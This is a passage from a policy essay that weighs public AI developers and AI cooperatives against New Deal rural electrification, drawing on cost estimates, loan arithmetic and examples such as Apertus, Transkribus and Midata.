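A model that lags behind the frontier is more useful for testing companies' claims about what they cannot do. Apertus's developers excluded data from websites that had opted out of AI training, even when they had collected the data before the owner objected. They also published enough for outsiders to check how they built the model. If a private developer tells a regulator that this is impossible, the regulator can cite Apertus. Morris Cooke could similarly challenge the power companies in 1935 because he had his own estimates of what a rural line should cost.

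A public developer with less capable models cannot set a safety standard for dangers that come from the most advanced abilities. A model that cannot break into a company's network provides no evidence about how to contain one that can. To set that standard, the public developer would have to build models nearly as capable as the private ones, at a cost of billions of dollars a year, and would become another competitor in the race. Voters could insist on a slower pace, but officials could also cite rivalry with private companies, or with China, as a reason to hurry.

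A public developer can stop only its own releases. If it reached the frontier, it would have to choose between openness, which makes it a good yardstick, and the ability to shut its model down.

### Cooperatives that build models

Cooperatives already own some AI systems, but they are small and specialized. Transkribus, a program that reads handwritten historical documents, began as a European research project. In 2019 its users, mainly archives, libraries, universities and scholars, formed a cooperative in Austria to keep it going, and the cooperative now has more than 200 members. They needed a tool that big companies had little reason to perfect, much as farmers needed power lines that private utilities did not want to build.

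A general-purpose model costs far more. Families paid $5 each, roughly $115 today, to join Pedernales Electric in 1938. If 10 million people paid $115 to join an AI cooperative, they would raise $1.15 billion. That would cover the $1 billion that Goldstein and Salib estimate for training a model like GPT-5, though not the research behind it.

A cooperative with 10 million members could not afford to keep up with the leading AI companies. Matching Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in early 2026 would cost each member about $1,800 a year. By the time the cooperative had trained a model comparable to GPT-5, it would be well over a year behind the leaders, and members could probably download a similar model for free.

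Cheap federal loans would not help as much as they helped farmers. The REA's authorized lending, $40 million a year for ten years, is worth about $9.5 billion today, or slightly more than Anthropic spent on computing in six months. A power line also earned money for the whole 25 years of the loan, while a model may be obsolete in two. The table shows the yearly payments on $1 billion:

| Length of loan | At 5% | At 3% | Saving |
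|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | $71 million | $57 million | 19% |
| 2 years | $538 million | $523 million | 3% |

A low interest rate matters most when the borrower has a long time to pay. On a two-year loan, nearly all of each payment repays principal. The government would also face a high risk of default if the cooperative's members left for a better model.

Workers could instead take over an existing company, but they could hardly afford one as valuable as Anthropic. OpenAI's employees successfully pressed for Sam Altman's return as chief executive in 2023 without owning the company. Workers at AI companies know more than anyone else about how the models behave, so worker control could improve safety. It could also reduce safety, since workers would share the profits from a quick release while outsiders bore most of the harm.

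People who supply training data have less power. Midata, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members decide which researchers can use their health records. This works because a medical study may need those particular records, but AI developers can usually do without any one person's writing. If OpenAI had shared 1% of its 2025 revenue of $13 billion among its 900 million weekly users, each would have received about 14 cents. Data cooperatives make more sense for groups with something scarce to sell, such as doctors who write and grade medical answers.

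### Cooperatives that share models

Most rural electric cooperatives bought their power wholesale, and an AI cooperative could do the equivalent by running a downloaded model or buying access in bulk. Electric and telephone cooperatives already share software through the National Information Solutions Cooperative, which its users own and which supplies billing and accounting systems to roughly 900 of them.

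Suppose 200 medical clinics jointly buy a $400,000 server to run a downloaded AI model for four years. With another $60,000 a year for power and a technician, each clinic pays $800 a year. Ten AI subscriptions at $20 a month each would cost a clinic $2,400 a year. The clinics would also keep patients' records on their own machine. The savings depend on the model being good enough and on the clinics keeping the server busy, since an idle server costs nearly as much as a busy one.

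A cooperative like this would have little influence over how developers build their models. Its board could refuse to install a new version but could not stop the developer from releasing it to everyone else. The cooperative would also become responsible for preventing misuse, which a small organization might do worse than Anthropic or Google. Ordinary members would have to follow technical decisions closely, but most electric cooperatives cannot get a tenth of their members to vote.

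An AI cooperative would also need somebody to keep releasing good models. A public developer could do this, as the TVA did when it generated the power that local cooperatives and city utilities sold. The government would then pay for training, which is the expensive part, and members would control the service they used every day. Apertus could be an early example of such a publicly developed model, for work that does not need the best one.

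If a cooperative bought access from a private developer instead, it should avoid the long contracts that tie some electric cooperatives to one supplier, because the cost of AI falls quickly.
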